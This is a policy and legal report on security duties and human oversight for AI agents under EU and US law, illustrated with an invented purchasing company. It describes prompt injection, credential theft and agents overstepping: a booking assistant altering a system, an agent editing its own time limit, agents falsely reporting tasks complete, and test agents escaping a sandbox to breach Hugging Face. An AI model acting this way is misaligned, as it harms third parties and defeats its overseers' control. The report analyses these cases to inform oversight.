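# Security duties for AI agents, and who watches them when they act faster than people can read

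## What AI agents do, through whom they act, and why few people read their actions

An AI agent is software in which a language model, an AI system that takes in and produces text, chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the next step to the person who asked, but an agent built on the same model can also search a supplier's catalogue, fill in the order form and pay, because its makers have connected the model to other software. Each request an agent makes to other software, such as to read a file, send a message or make a payment, is called a tool call. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents similarly in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), as at least one generative model plus software that equips it with tools, running in some cases with "little to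 no human oversight".

People who use an agent state a goal and let the agent decide the procedure, so they hand over judgment along with the work. Passi and Singh call this delegating discretion in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a study based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. An organisation therefore cannot list in advance every action its agents will take, as it could with an ordinary script.

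Customers usually buy or install an agentic product, which is an AI agent together with its tools, permissions, settings and safeguards. Much of what matters for security is in these additions to the agent. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used products as of the end of 2025 and found that most relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The products still behaved quite differently. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before a checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, carried on by itself once a user had started it.

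Most tool calls only look something up. A consequential action is a tool call that spends money, sends something outside the organisation, or changes or deletes a record.

### One purchase and the parties to it

An invented company uses AI agents for its routine purchasing. A site manager asks an agent for forty boxes of nitrile gloves at no more than 600 dollars. The manager is the user, and the company is the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. A provider is the company that develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name (European Union law has exact definitions of "deployer" and "provider"). This example has two providers. An agent provider sold the company the purchasing product, and a model provider supplies the language model inside it. The company has also given the agent credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that let their holder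 into a system.

The product sends the model the manager's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a tool call, perhaps a catalogue search. The product's software runs the search and sends the results back to the model, which picks the next call. This loop continues until the order is placed or the agent stops without placing it. The search tool may come from another firm, the tool supplier. The whole process may run on a platform, such as a cloud host or a project tracker that lets its customers build agents. An order then goes to the payment network and the seller. The platform and the payment network are intermediaries, because the agent's action passes through their services before it takes effect.

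Arrangements vary, and one company often fills several roles, but a typical division looks like this.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can usually stop |
|---|---|---|
| User | The request, the progress display and the result | The current run, if the product has a stop control |
| Deployer | Its own records and invoices, and whatever logs the product supplies | The permissions and credentials of every agent it knows about |
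| Agent provider | The sequence of tool calls, if the product runs on its servers | A tool call, a run or a customer's account |
| Model provider | The text of each request to the model, including earlier results | The model's reply, or the customer's access |
| Tool supplier | Calls to its own tool | Those calls |
| Platform | Activity in the account that the agent uses | The account, and with it every agent inside |
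| Payment network | The payment and a fingerprint of the basket | The payment |
| Seller | The basket, the delivery address and the payment details | The order, until it ships |

The payment entry follows AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by agents. The seller signs a description of the basket, and the payment side receives only a hash of that description, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the contents. On the payment side, AP2's *Core Concepts* lists a wallet that holds the card details, the seller's payment processor, the network and the card issuer. The wallet and the network can check that a payment belongs to one particular basket and keeps within the limits the user approved, and can refuse it otherwise, but they cannot see which goods are in the basket. In a dispute, the agent or the seller has to supply the basket description, and the specification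 leaves an automated way of fetching it to a later version.

AP2 also has two modes. With the human present, the user sees the finished basket and approves it. With the human absent, the user approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent later assembles the basket and signs for it without the user seeing it. The specification, at version 0.2, is a design, and firms that have not adopted it may pass along more or less information.

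Sellers may not know that they are dealing with an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 products in the index had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection, and only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests so that websites could verify where they came from. Payment companies have begun to offer a remedy. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol*, for example, gives sellers a cryptographic way to distinguish Visa-approved agents from other bots.

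A model provider processes the text behind each of an agent's choices but sees little of the agent's work as a whole. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports that it cannot reliably join the separate requests from a customer's agent into one session. If an agent orders a financial trade, Anthropic cannot tell whether the trade took place or was part of a test. It also cannot see whether a person at the customer's end reviews each action.

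The deployer is best placed to reconstruct what an agent did, since the request, the credentials and the invoice are all its own, but it may lack the records. Help Net Security's *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody’s watching how they use it* (2026) covers data that Nudge Security, a security software vendor, collected from its customers. Agents there often ran on the credentials of the employee who had set them up, so the logs showed the employee and did not show which actions the agent took. Staufer and colleagues found that 12 of the 30 products offered no usage monitoring, or only notified users when they hit a rate limit. Four had no documented way to stop a run, and some business platforms could only stop all agents at once.

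### Three ways an agent does harm

An outsider can steer an agent, usually by prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Suppose a glove seller adds a line to its product page asking any assistant that compares prices to end its summary with the word "pineapple". When the manager asks for a comparison, the agent gives a sound one that ends in "pineapple". The seller did not need to break into any system. The model receives both the manager's request and the seller's page as text, and it cannot reliably tell whose instructions to follow. The seller could use the same method to ask for the company's order history.

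*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and partner agencies abroad, describes a harmful version of prompt injection in which an attacker puts instructions in phishing emails to make an agent that monitors a mailbox download malware. Researchers have found prompt-injection weaknesses in products on the market, and Staufer and colleagues record them in two of the five browser agents they covered.

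A thief can also use an agent's credentials without involving the agent. In 2025 attackers stole access tokens that customers had granted to Drift, an AI chat tool from Salesloft. They used the tokens to take data from hundreds of companies' accounts at Salesforce, which hosts customer records, according to Help Net Security. Such tokens stay valid until someone revokes them, often long after the employee who approved them has stopped using the tool.

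In other cases an agent exceeds its instructions unprompted. In August, ASD (2026) issued a notice about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. According to ABC News, the assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the agent could not undo it. Passi and Singh describe an older case in which a research agent from the developer Sakana AI hit a time limit on its experiments and tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

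Some cases fit more than one of these categories. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes Anthropic's trial of an agent that ran an office vending machine. The agent sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version at the *Wall Street Journal* lost more than 1,000 dollars and gave away a games console. The case is partly one of outside influence, because customers openly steered the agent, and partly one of bad judgment, because a better agent would have refused them.

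The distinction is still useful because the three failures leave different traces. Prompt injection leaves hostile text in something the agent read, and often an action unrelated to the task. Credential theft may leave no trace in the agent's own log, because the thief calls the other company's service directly. An agent that oversteps has read nothing hostile, and its action advances the task, so a reviewer who checks only whether the action serves the goal will approve it. NIST focuses on risks that come from the model and sets aside those that agents share with other software, such as weak authentication. That is reasonable for a research agenda, but a company securing a product has to deal with both.

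### How much there is to read

The invented company's agents make 50,000 tool calls a day. Of these, 1,000 are consequential, including all 5 that are harmful. At one minute per call, reading every call would take 833 hours a day, or about 119 people reading for seven hours each. Reading only the consequential calls would take about 17 hours, or two to three people.

So a company of this kind can afford to have people read the 1,000 actions that matter, provided that it can pick them out reliably. But it is hard for readers to stay attentive when 199 of every 200 actions are harmless, and a minute may not be enough to judge a payment whose explanation lies forty calls earlier. If they read the day's list in the evening, the money from any harmful payment will already be gone.

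The figures are made up, though the proportion of consequential actions is not far-fetched. Anthropic used its own model to classify about a million tool calls from its customers' agents, and the model labeled 0.8% of them irreversible. The example's 2% also includes reversible changes. No comparable evidence supports the figure of five harmful actions, which is included only to illustrate the arithmetic.

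The same study gives the best public measurements of how long agents run unattended. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the median stretch of work between a person's instruction and the agent's next stop was about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Across customers' agents, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones.

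These data come from one provider, and nearly half the tool calls were for software engineering, where a person can test the result. *AI Agent Autonomy*, a more recent analysis by jellyfishresearch, reports that the longest 0.1% of runs lasted more than an hour and that over 80% of the long runs had little supervision. It is a blog, so it is a weaker source.

The number of agents each company has is harder to establish. Help Net Security reports that among Nudge Security's customers with at least one agent, the median had seven, often spread over two or more platforms. Surveys of managers seem to disagree about how much agents can do on their own. In Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026), 59% of 3,600 decision-makers at large companies said their chatbots and virtual agents could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with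 no human approval. PYMNTS, which studied large US companies in November 2026, found 89% using agents but only 20% willing to let them complete tasks, even with approval. The first survey covered what systems can already do, including some that aren't agents, while the second covered what executives would permit. Both could be accurate, in which case some agents are probably doing more than the people in charge would say they allow.

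### What each party should owe, and what can count as watching

Suppose one of the five harmful actions is a payment to a false supplier, caused by text injected into a catalogue. The tool supplier could have screened the catalogue, the agent provider could have kept catalogue text from triggering payments, the company could have limited the agent to known suppliers, and the payment network could have refused the transfer. Each can fairly say that another was better placed to prevent the loss. Gardhouse and colleagues call this the "many hands" problem and argue that requiring providers to disclose information does not solve it. Passi and Singh worry that, in the meantime, the blame often falls on a user who could do little more than pause the agent. This leaves open what each party should owe, given what it can see and stop.

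A log that nobody opens may be valuable after an incident, but it will not prevent one. Passi and Singh set four conditions for effective oversight: the overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, observe enough of its actions, have meaningful control over it, and intervene in time. They also point out that an agent loses most of its practical value if every action needs review, so workable oversight has to be selective.

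Companies have three main tools for controlling agents' actions. An approval gate holds an action until a person accepts or refuses it. A hard limit is a fixed rule, such as a spending cap, that software applies before an action takes effect. An automated monitor is software, often another language model, that checks an agent's actions and can block them or raise an alert.

An automated monitor needs testing on its detection rate, the share of harmful actions it flags, and its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless actions it flags. An alert also has to lead to action, which is measured by the time to stop, the time from an agent's first harmful action until the agent can no longer act. Two or three people who read all 1,000 of the invented company's consequential actions might well find all five harmful ones. But if they find them the next morning, the time to stop is most of a day, and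 at 50,000 calls a day the agents will have made tens of thousands more by then.

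## Finding who owes which duty under European Union law

Two general laws impose most of the security duties for AI agents, which have no separate category in European Union law. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to how much harm their use could do, and the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) regulates the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. The European Commission's short answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the Act's existing definitions cover agents, so the ordinary rules apply to them.

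Each party's duties therefore depend on what the agent does and how its maker supplies it. The same language model with the same tools brings few duties when it summarises meetings, but many when it ranks job applicants.

### Three steps for classifying an agentic product

The procedure here follows *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study of what EU rules require of companies that supply agents.

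1. List the agent's external actions, the data it can read, the systems it connects to and the people it can affect.
2. Decide whether its use is high-risk under the AI Act.
3. Decide whether it is a "product with digital elements" under the CRA.

Nannini and colleagues treat making this list as the provider's basic task, because adding a single tool can bring in another law. For each tool, they ask whether it processes personal data, works with a connected device such as a smart meter, publishes or moderates content on a platform, or operates in a regulated sector such as health or finance. The list should cover what the agent can do, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, if a purchasing product can send email from the manager's account, the list should include sending email even if the sales material never mentions it.

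For the second step, the AI Act treats two groups of systems as high-risk. The first is AI that is a product covered by the other EU safety laws listed in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, education, employment, credit scoring of individuals, law enforcement and migration. A provider can claim an exemption for an Annex III system that poses no significant risk, for instance because it does only a narrow procedural task, but the provider must document its reasoning and register the system. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption.

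**The purchasing agent** searches catalogues, reads sellers' pages and past orders, writes to sellers, places orders and pays. None of these tasks appears in Annex III of the AI Act, so the agent is not high-risk, even if it spends a company's money all day. The Act's duties on logs, human oversight and cybersecurity therefore do not apply to it.

That could change if the company gave the agent other work, such as scoring the creditworthiness of sole traders or ranking candidates for a buyer's job, because the agent would then fall under Annex III. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's purpose in this way takes on the duties of its provider, so the company could become the provider without writing any code. The original provider must then supply documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing, unless it had clearly specified that its system must not be turned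 into a high-risk one. Many providers will probably include that restriction in their terms.

**The screening agent.** A second agent reads CVs, ranks applicants, books interviews and sends rejections. Annex III lists recruitment, so this agent is high-risk regardless of how its provider describes the technology. A tool that only finds a free hour for people a recruiter has already chosen might qualify for the exemption, but one that uses applicants' attributes to decide who gets an interview would not.

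The Commission's draft guidelines on this classification were out in July 2026, according to *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a briefing by the law firm Paul, Weiss. A provider with a borderline product should write down its reasoning for the classification now and check it against the final guidelines.

### Which AI Act duties apply now

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses. Days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the start to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. Its stated reasons were that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

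The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period. If a provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit of a given type and model before the cut-off date in Article 111(2), it may keep supplying that model without the new duties as long as the design stays the same. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. What counts as a change of design will matter a great deal for agents, because their makers often replace the underlying AI model.

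Transparency duties have applied to both ordinary and high-risk agents since 2 August 2026. Under Article 50, a provider must design a system that interacts directly with people so that they know they are dealing with AI. This duty is relevant if the purchasing agent negotiates by email with a seller's employee, but not if it fills in a web form that only software reads. The European Commission (2026) issued guidelines on Article 50 in July, and Mishcon de Reya's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* reports that they include wording specific to agents.

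Model providers have separate duties, which the Omnibus did not postpone. They must give technical documentation to companies that build on their models. Providers of the models with the greatest potential for large-scale harm must also test and secure them and report incidents. In its answer on agents, the Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it belongs in that group. These duties concern the model and do not make its provider responsible for checking whether a particular customer's agent has paid a false supplier.

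### What a high-risk agent's provider and deployer must do

Articles 12, 14 and 15 set requirements for the system, which the provider must meet before selling it. Article 26 sets duties for the deployer.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can later trace dangerous situations, changes to the system and how it performed in use. Nannini and colleagues argue that a list of tool calls is not enough for an agent. They say the record should also show how the steps connect, so that a reader can see why the agent changed plans or which search result led to a rejection. In April 2026 they judged that no common framework for building agents produced such records.

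The record also has to draw on a source other than the agent's own account of its work. The paper cites tests of deployed agents by Shapira and colleagues, in which some agents reported that they had completed tasks when the state of the computer system showed otherwise. A useful log of the screening agent would record both the agent's statement that it sent a rejection and the email server's confirmation that the rejection went out.

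**Cybersecurity.** Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires a system to resist outsiders who try to alter how it behaves, including through inputs designed to make the model err. The article does not name prompt injection, but hiding instructions in a CV, as an applicant might, is very close to the attacks it describes.

Nannini and colleagues infer that the provider must enforce restrictions outside the model. In their example, an agent that summarises email should have permission to read the inbox but no technical means of sending or deleting messages, because the model may fail to follow a written instruction such as "do not delete files". This is their interpretation of a broadly worded article, and the standard meant to give it detail was still a draft. The interpretation is still strong, because a model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a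 stranger's.

**Deployers.** Article 26 requires the company that uses a high-risk system to:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it presents a risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before using it at work, and tell the people about whom it helps to make decisions.

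The company must keep only the logs "under its control". If the screening product runs on the provider's servers and has no export function, the company may have almost nothing to keep. Weak usage monitoring was common among the 30 agent products in the index, so a buyer should agree with the provider on access to the logs before signing the contract.

**Suppliers.** Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or service used in it. The agreement sets out the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

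This works for a CV parser that the provider chose a year ago, but poorly for an agent that finds a new tool in an online registry during a task, because nobody could have negotiated an agreement with the tool's supplier beforehand. Nannini and colleagues point out that such suppliers fall almost entirely outside the Act's categories, and that the provider has no legal way to make them cooperate.

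**Supervisors.** If one corporate group makes both the model and the agent, usually only the AI Office, a part of the Commission, can enforce the Act against the provider. National authorities supervise most other providers, and they supervise deployers outside the provider's group. The invented company's agent provider buys its model from another firm, so the provider and the company would both answer to national authorities.

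### Could anyone at the company do what Article 14 asks?

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. In Nannini and colleagues' summary, the overseer must know what the system can and cannot do, and be able to follow its work and "to intervene or interrupt when necessary". The design must suit the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the setting in which people use it.

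The purchasing agents are exempt from Article 14, but they make a good test of it because their workload has already been calculated. If it did apply, the provider could explain to an overseer what the tools do and where the agent tends to go wrong, even though nobody could list all its future actions. Two or three people could monitor the consequential calls, but could not also monitor all the rest.

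Intervening is harder, because a payment may be irreversible within seconds. The two or three readers could stop a bad payment only if the software held each payment until they had read it. The company could probably satisfy Article 14 if it had enough readers and required their approval for consequential actions, but one person with a dashboard and a stop button would not be enough.

Nannini and colleagues stress that Article 14 requires appropriate and proportionate measures, so not every action has to be held for approval. An action with an acceptable remaining risk can go ahead and be reviewed later. They argue that later review is insufficient when an irreversible action leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and that a person must then be able to step in as it happens. They also suggest that while one action waits for approval, the software should let the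 agent continue with work that does not depend on it.

The screening agent is hard to oversee for a different reason. Suppose 300 people apply for a job at the company, the agent ranks them, and a recruiter reads the top 20 applications. The recruiter has time to review the ranking, since a rejection can wait a day, but never sees the other 280 applications. Someone who reads one file at a time is also unlikely to notice that the agent marks down people with gaps in their careers. The recruiter needs figures for all 300 applicants to find that out, and the authority to act on those figures, since a button that reverses a single rejection would not help much.

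If the provider leaves these things out, the overseer becomes a "liability sponge", the legal scholar Fink's term, cited by Nannini and colleagues, for someone who takes the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented.

### The argument that some high-risk agents cannot comply

The most far-reaching claim in *AI Agents Under EU Law* concerns behavioural drift, a change in how an agent behaves after its release. Suppose the screening agent keeps a memory between vacancies. Over six months it stores notes on which candidates the managers liked, and its rankings gradually change even though the provider has not issued a new version. If the provider did not save earlier copies of the memory, it cannot rerun January's applications to see whether the agent would now treat them differently.

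Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must assess it and declare that it meets the Act's requirements. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The Act defines this as a later change that the provider did not foresee in the first assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Nannini and colleagues apply the definition to three situations.

- **Planned adaptation.** The agent picks tools from a documented list, or uses information from earlier in the same session. If the provider foresaw and tested this, it is not a substantial modification.
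- **Continued training.** The provider updates the model itself with data from customers' use. This may be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not cover it.
- **Emergent drift.** The agent combines tools in ways nobody anticipated, or accumulated memory alters its behaviour. This is the hardest case, since there may be no particular moment at which the system changed.

The paper argues that a provider that cannot detect emergent drift cannot show that the agent still behaves as it did when assessed. The provider therefore cannot show that the agent still meets the requirements on logs, oversight, accuracy and robustness, or that the product is being monitored properly after sale. The paper concludes that high-risk agents with untraceable drift cannot lawfully go on the EU market.

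Testing everything beforehand is not feasible, because an agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps has up to *k*ⁿ possible tool sequences. With 10 tools and 8 steps, that is 100 million sequences, not counting the different things the agent could write in each call.

In April 2026 the paper described this as the current legal position. The Omnibus has since made the timing out of date, because the requirements will not bind a screening agent until December 2027. The remaining question is whether such an agent could comply then.

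The conclusion is also narrower than it first appears, because it depends on the word "untraceable". A provider could clear the agent's memory after each vacancy, fix the list of tools and save dated copies of the settings. Nannini and colleagues similarly recommend taking regular snapshots of tools, memory and rules, comparing them with the behaviour originally assessed, and setting a threshold beyond which the provider reassesses the product. They accept that the draft standards do not require identical outputs every time. They also write that a provider need not have solved these engineering problems before sale, as long as it has addressed them as far as the requirements demand. That is a little hard to reconcile with their unqualified conclusion. Their argument is stronger against selling a hiring agent with an unrecorded, ever-growing memory than against hiring agents in general.

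Whether drift legally counts as a modification is still uncertain. EU product law developed the concept for distinct events, such as a software update, so it fits gradual change badly. The uncertainty could help providers. If drift is not a change of "design", an agent that qualifies for the Omnibus's grace period might drift a long way without losing it.

The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and its answer on agents does not address drift. The AI Act requires the Commission to issue guidance on substantial modification. The Omnibus also requires it to publish guidance on monitoring products after sale by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin for Annex III systems.

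### When an agent is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) does not depend on whether a system is classed as high-risk, so it could apply to the purchasing agent where the AI Act's security duties do not. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents has applied since 11 September 2026, and its main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer. According to the text in cyberresilienceact.eu's *The Cyber Resilience Act*, an independent guide, this is whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name or trademark, even free of charge. The agent provider in the purchasing example would be the manufacturer. So would a reseller that put its own brand on the product. The company that merely uses the product would not. Nor would a company that built an agent solely for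 its own staff, because it would not be supplying the agent to anyone. (Under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk agent for itself is both provider and deployer.)

Cloud services are more difficult. The CRA covers a software or hardware product together with its "remote data processing". This means processing at a distance that the product needs to perform one of its functions, using software that the manufacturer designed or had designed under its responsibility.

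If an agent provider supplies a desktop application that sends each purchasing request to the provider's own servers, the CRA covers the application as a product. It also covers the servers' software, because the application could not buy anything without it. When the provider offers the same agent only through a website, there is no separate product for the servers to support, and Nannini and colleagues conclude that a purely web-based agent may fall outside the CRA. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026) states more broadly that most agents are covered. The definition seems to support the narrower reading for agents that customers reach only through a browser, so two products that place identical orders could have different security duties because one of them has an app.

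If another company designed the language model and runs it on its own servers, the model was probably not developed under the agent provider's responsibility, and would then not count as part of the product's remote processing. The agent provider would still have to consider the risks of relying on it.

### What the product must do, and what its user can switch off

Annex I of the CRA lists the security requirements. Many apply only where relevant, based on the manufacturer's own risk assessment. Three of the requirements matter particularly for agents.

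**Access control.** The product must protect against unauthorised access with suitable means, such as authentication and identity management, and must report possible unauthorised access. This would help against a thief who uses stolen credentials, but less against prompt injection, where the agent already has permission to do what the attacker wants.

The manufacturer must be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. Where appropriate, these install automatically by default, though users can postpone them or opt out. There is often no definite fix for a model's tendency to follow hostile text, as there usually is for a faulty login page, and a replacement model may introduce new behaviour along with the improvement.

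The product must record and monitor relevant internal activity, including access or changes to data, services or functions, and the user must be able to opt out.

The opt-out makes sense for a person who does not want a home device to keep a history. For a purchasing agent, it means that the manufacturer must provide a recording function, but the CRA does not require the company using the agent to leave it on. It is also unclear how far "internal activity" extends to an order placed on someone else's website. If the agent is high-risk, the AI Act separately requires its deployer to keep logs, and the CRA's opt-out does not cancel that duty. A company that wants reliable records of its purchasing agents should therefore make recording compulsory in its own policy and limit who can turn it off.

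Manufacturers have little detailed guidance on these duties. Nannini and colleagues count 41 standards planned to support the Cyber Resilience Act, none of them specifically for AI agents. The group drafting the standard for browsers agreed to leave out browsers with agent features because practice was not yet settled. Most of the general technical standards are due on 30 October 2027, about six weeks before the requirements apply.

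### How compliance with one law counts towards the other

A screening agent supplied as an application may fall under both laws. Under Article 12 of the CRA, its provider does not have to prove the same security twice. If the product and the manufacturer's processes meet the CRA's essential requirements, the product counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity (the formal statement that a product complies) covers those requirements. The Omnibus repeats this rule in Article 42 of the AI Act without changing its effect.

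Mishcon de Reya describes this as compliance with Article 15, which is too broad because Article 15 also covers accuracy and robustness, and meeting the CRA does not show whether an agent ranks applicants correctly. The effect is also limited to what the declaration covers. Nannini and colleagues observe that the CRA's general standards cover matters such as access control and encryption, but not prompt injection or manipulated training data. A provider relying on those standards alone would have a weak basis for claiming that it had dealt with hostile CVs. Someone checking such a product should ask to see where the declaration and its supporting documents address attacks on the model.

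A web-only screening agent that falls outside the CRA cannot use this route, and its provider must meet Article 15 directly.

### Who pays for harm, and which other laws apply

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm caused by a defective product, even if they were not careless. An injured person still has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, the court will presume a defect, which the manufacturer can try to rebut. Good records can therefore help both the manufacturer and the injured person.

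The directive is less useful for the harms in this report's examples. It compensates individuals for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but leaves out property and data used for professional purposes. A person whose home assistant wiped the family photographs could have a claim. The invented company could not use the directive to recover a payment to a false supplier, and would have to rely on its contracts or on national law. A rejected applicant could not use it to claim for discrimination or a lost salary. Nannini and colleagues give the example of a client who loses money because a financial agent relied on old data, and describe the provider as strictly liable. That looks doubtful, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in October 2025.

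**GDPR.** The General Data Protection Regulation already applies to almost every agent, since names, emails and order histories are personal data. It requires appropriate security and restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, which could include an automatic rejection. The deployer is usually responsible for how the agent uses personal data, because it decides the purpose. Nannini and colleagues report that Spain's data protection authority confirmed this in guidance on agents in February 2026. The authority also advised against running an agent without human oversight if it reads untrusted material, accesses sensitive data and takes actions that affect people. The screening agent does all three, since it reads CVs that strangers wrote, holds personal files and rejects applicants. This gives the company a reason to put a person in the process well before December 2027.

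**NIS2**, the directive on the security of important services, requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport and health to manage cybersecurity risks, including those from suppliers. It also covers many cloud providers, so a web-based agent outside the CRA may still come from a company with security duties under NIS2. Those duties apply to the provider's organisation and services as a whole and do not specify which features each agent must have.

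The **Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)** has applied to banks, insurers, payment institutions and other financial firms since January 2025. These firms must manage the risks from their technology suppliers, and they pass many of the requirements on to those suppliers by contract. An agent provider that sells to a bank will therefore have DORA requirements in its contract even if no financial regulator supervises it directly.

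### Duties, parties and gaps

| Duty | Who owes it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Let people know they are dealing with AI (AI Act, Article 50, since August 2026) | Agent provider | Does not help a seller whose orders only software reads |
| Document the model, and manage the largest risks (AI Act, in force) | Model provider | No duty to check an individual customer's agent for harmful actions |
| Record events (AI Act, Article 12, from December 2027 for Annex III uses) | Provider of a high-risk agent | The purchasing agent is exempt |
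| Make human oversight possible (Article 14, same date) | Provider of a high-risk agent | The overseer may lack the time or the overall figures needed to notice a problem |
| Resist attacks (Article 15, same date) | Provider of a high-risk agent | Prompt injection has no dependable fix, and the standard is unfinished |
| Assign overseers, monitor use and keep logs (Article 26, same date) | Deployer of a high-risk agent | Covers only logs under the deployer's control |
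| Agree to supply information and access (Article 25, same date) | Provider of a high-risk agent and its suppliers | Tools that an agent finds during a task, and free open-source tools |
| Control access, supply updates and offer activity records (CRA, Annex I, from December 2027) | Manufacturer | In-house agents, probably web-only agents, and users who switch recording off |
| Compensate for a defective product (Product Liability Directive, from 9 December 2026) | Manufacturer | Companies' losses, purely financial loss and discrimination |
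| Protect personal data (GDPR, in force) | Deployer, and the agent provider when it handles data for the deployer | Harmful actions that involve no personal data |
| Manage cybersecurity risks (NIS2 and DORA, in force) | Organisations in the sectors covered | Ordinary companies outside those sectors |
| Watch a purchasing agent's actions and stop harmful ones | Nobody, under the AI Act or the CRA | The company must arrange this itself or by contract |

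## Finding who owes which duty under United States law, bills, contracts and official guidance

No federal statute in the United States sets security duties for AI agents in general. A company that runs purchasing agents has to work out its legal position from older laws on hacking, negligence, agency and consumer protection, and then from its contracts, which can move much of the cost from one firm to another. Members of Congress have proposed duties specific to agents, but none of the four main bills had become law as of the latest reports on them.

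### Why hacking law fits an unrequested break-in badly

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, assumes that a person decided to break in. It punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed the access they have.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed off and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Nobody seems to have decided that they should. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them carried out the attack, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The agents used stolen credentials and were looking for information that would help them with a task, according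 to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026).

A person who carried out the Hugging Face attack would probably have committed a crime. In *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the law firm Dickinson Wright quotes a statement in which OpenAI blames "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". Some legal experts told the Los Angeles Times that a criminal investigation would face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models to break into other networks. FBI director Kash Patel seemed to agree when he told Congress that the bureau should pursue people who build models in order to commit crimes, as opposed to developers whose lawful model a criminal later alters. The attack fits neither description, since OpenAI built its models lawfully and no criminal is known to have altered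 them.

The CFAA's offence of recklessly causing damage does not fill the gap, because it applies only to someone who first gained access intentionally and without authorisation. Victims can sue under the Act, but they too must show that someone violated it.

The purchasing agent raises a separate problem of authorisation, because the company has given it valid credentials. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people exceed their authorised access when they enter parts of a system that are off limits to them, not when they misuse parts they may enter. Suppose text injected into a catalogue makes the agent send the company's order history to a rival. The agent has read only files it was allowed to read. The rival meant to obtain them but never logged in, so a prosecutor would have to argue that the rival gained access through the agent.

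The CFAA works much better against a thief who steals an agent's credentials and uses them directly, as in the theft of Salesloft's tokens, because a person did that on purpose and without permission. It is weakest when an agent exceeds its instructions unprompted.

### What negligence, agency law and consumer protection can reach

Liability under other laws depends on how the company behaved, so it does not require a guilty mind behind each of the agent's actions. At a panel for congressional staff in October, Aaron Rieke, a former official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, said, "The lawyers aren't coming for the model; they're coming for your company." Keith (2026), in *Panel*, reports Rieke's account of the main possibilities.

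A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions, and by that failure caused an injury that the law recognises. In a claim over the Hugging Face attack, a court would ask whether OpenAI had isolated its training environment well enough, monitored the agents, and acted quickly once it knew, and the answers would not depend on what the agents "intended".

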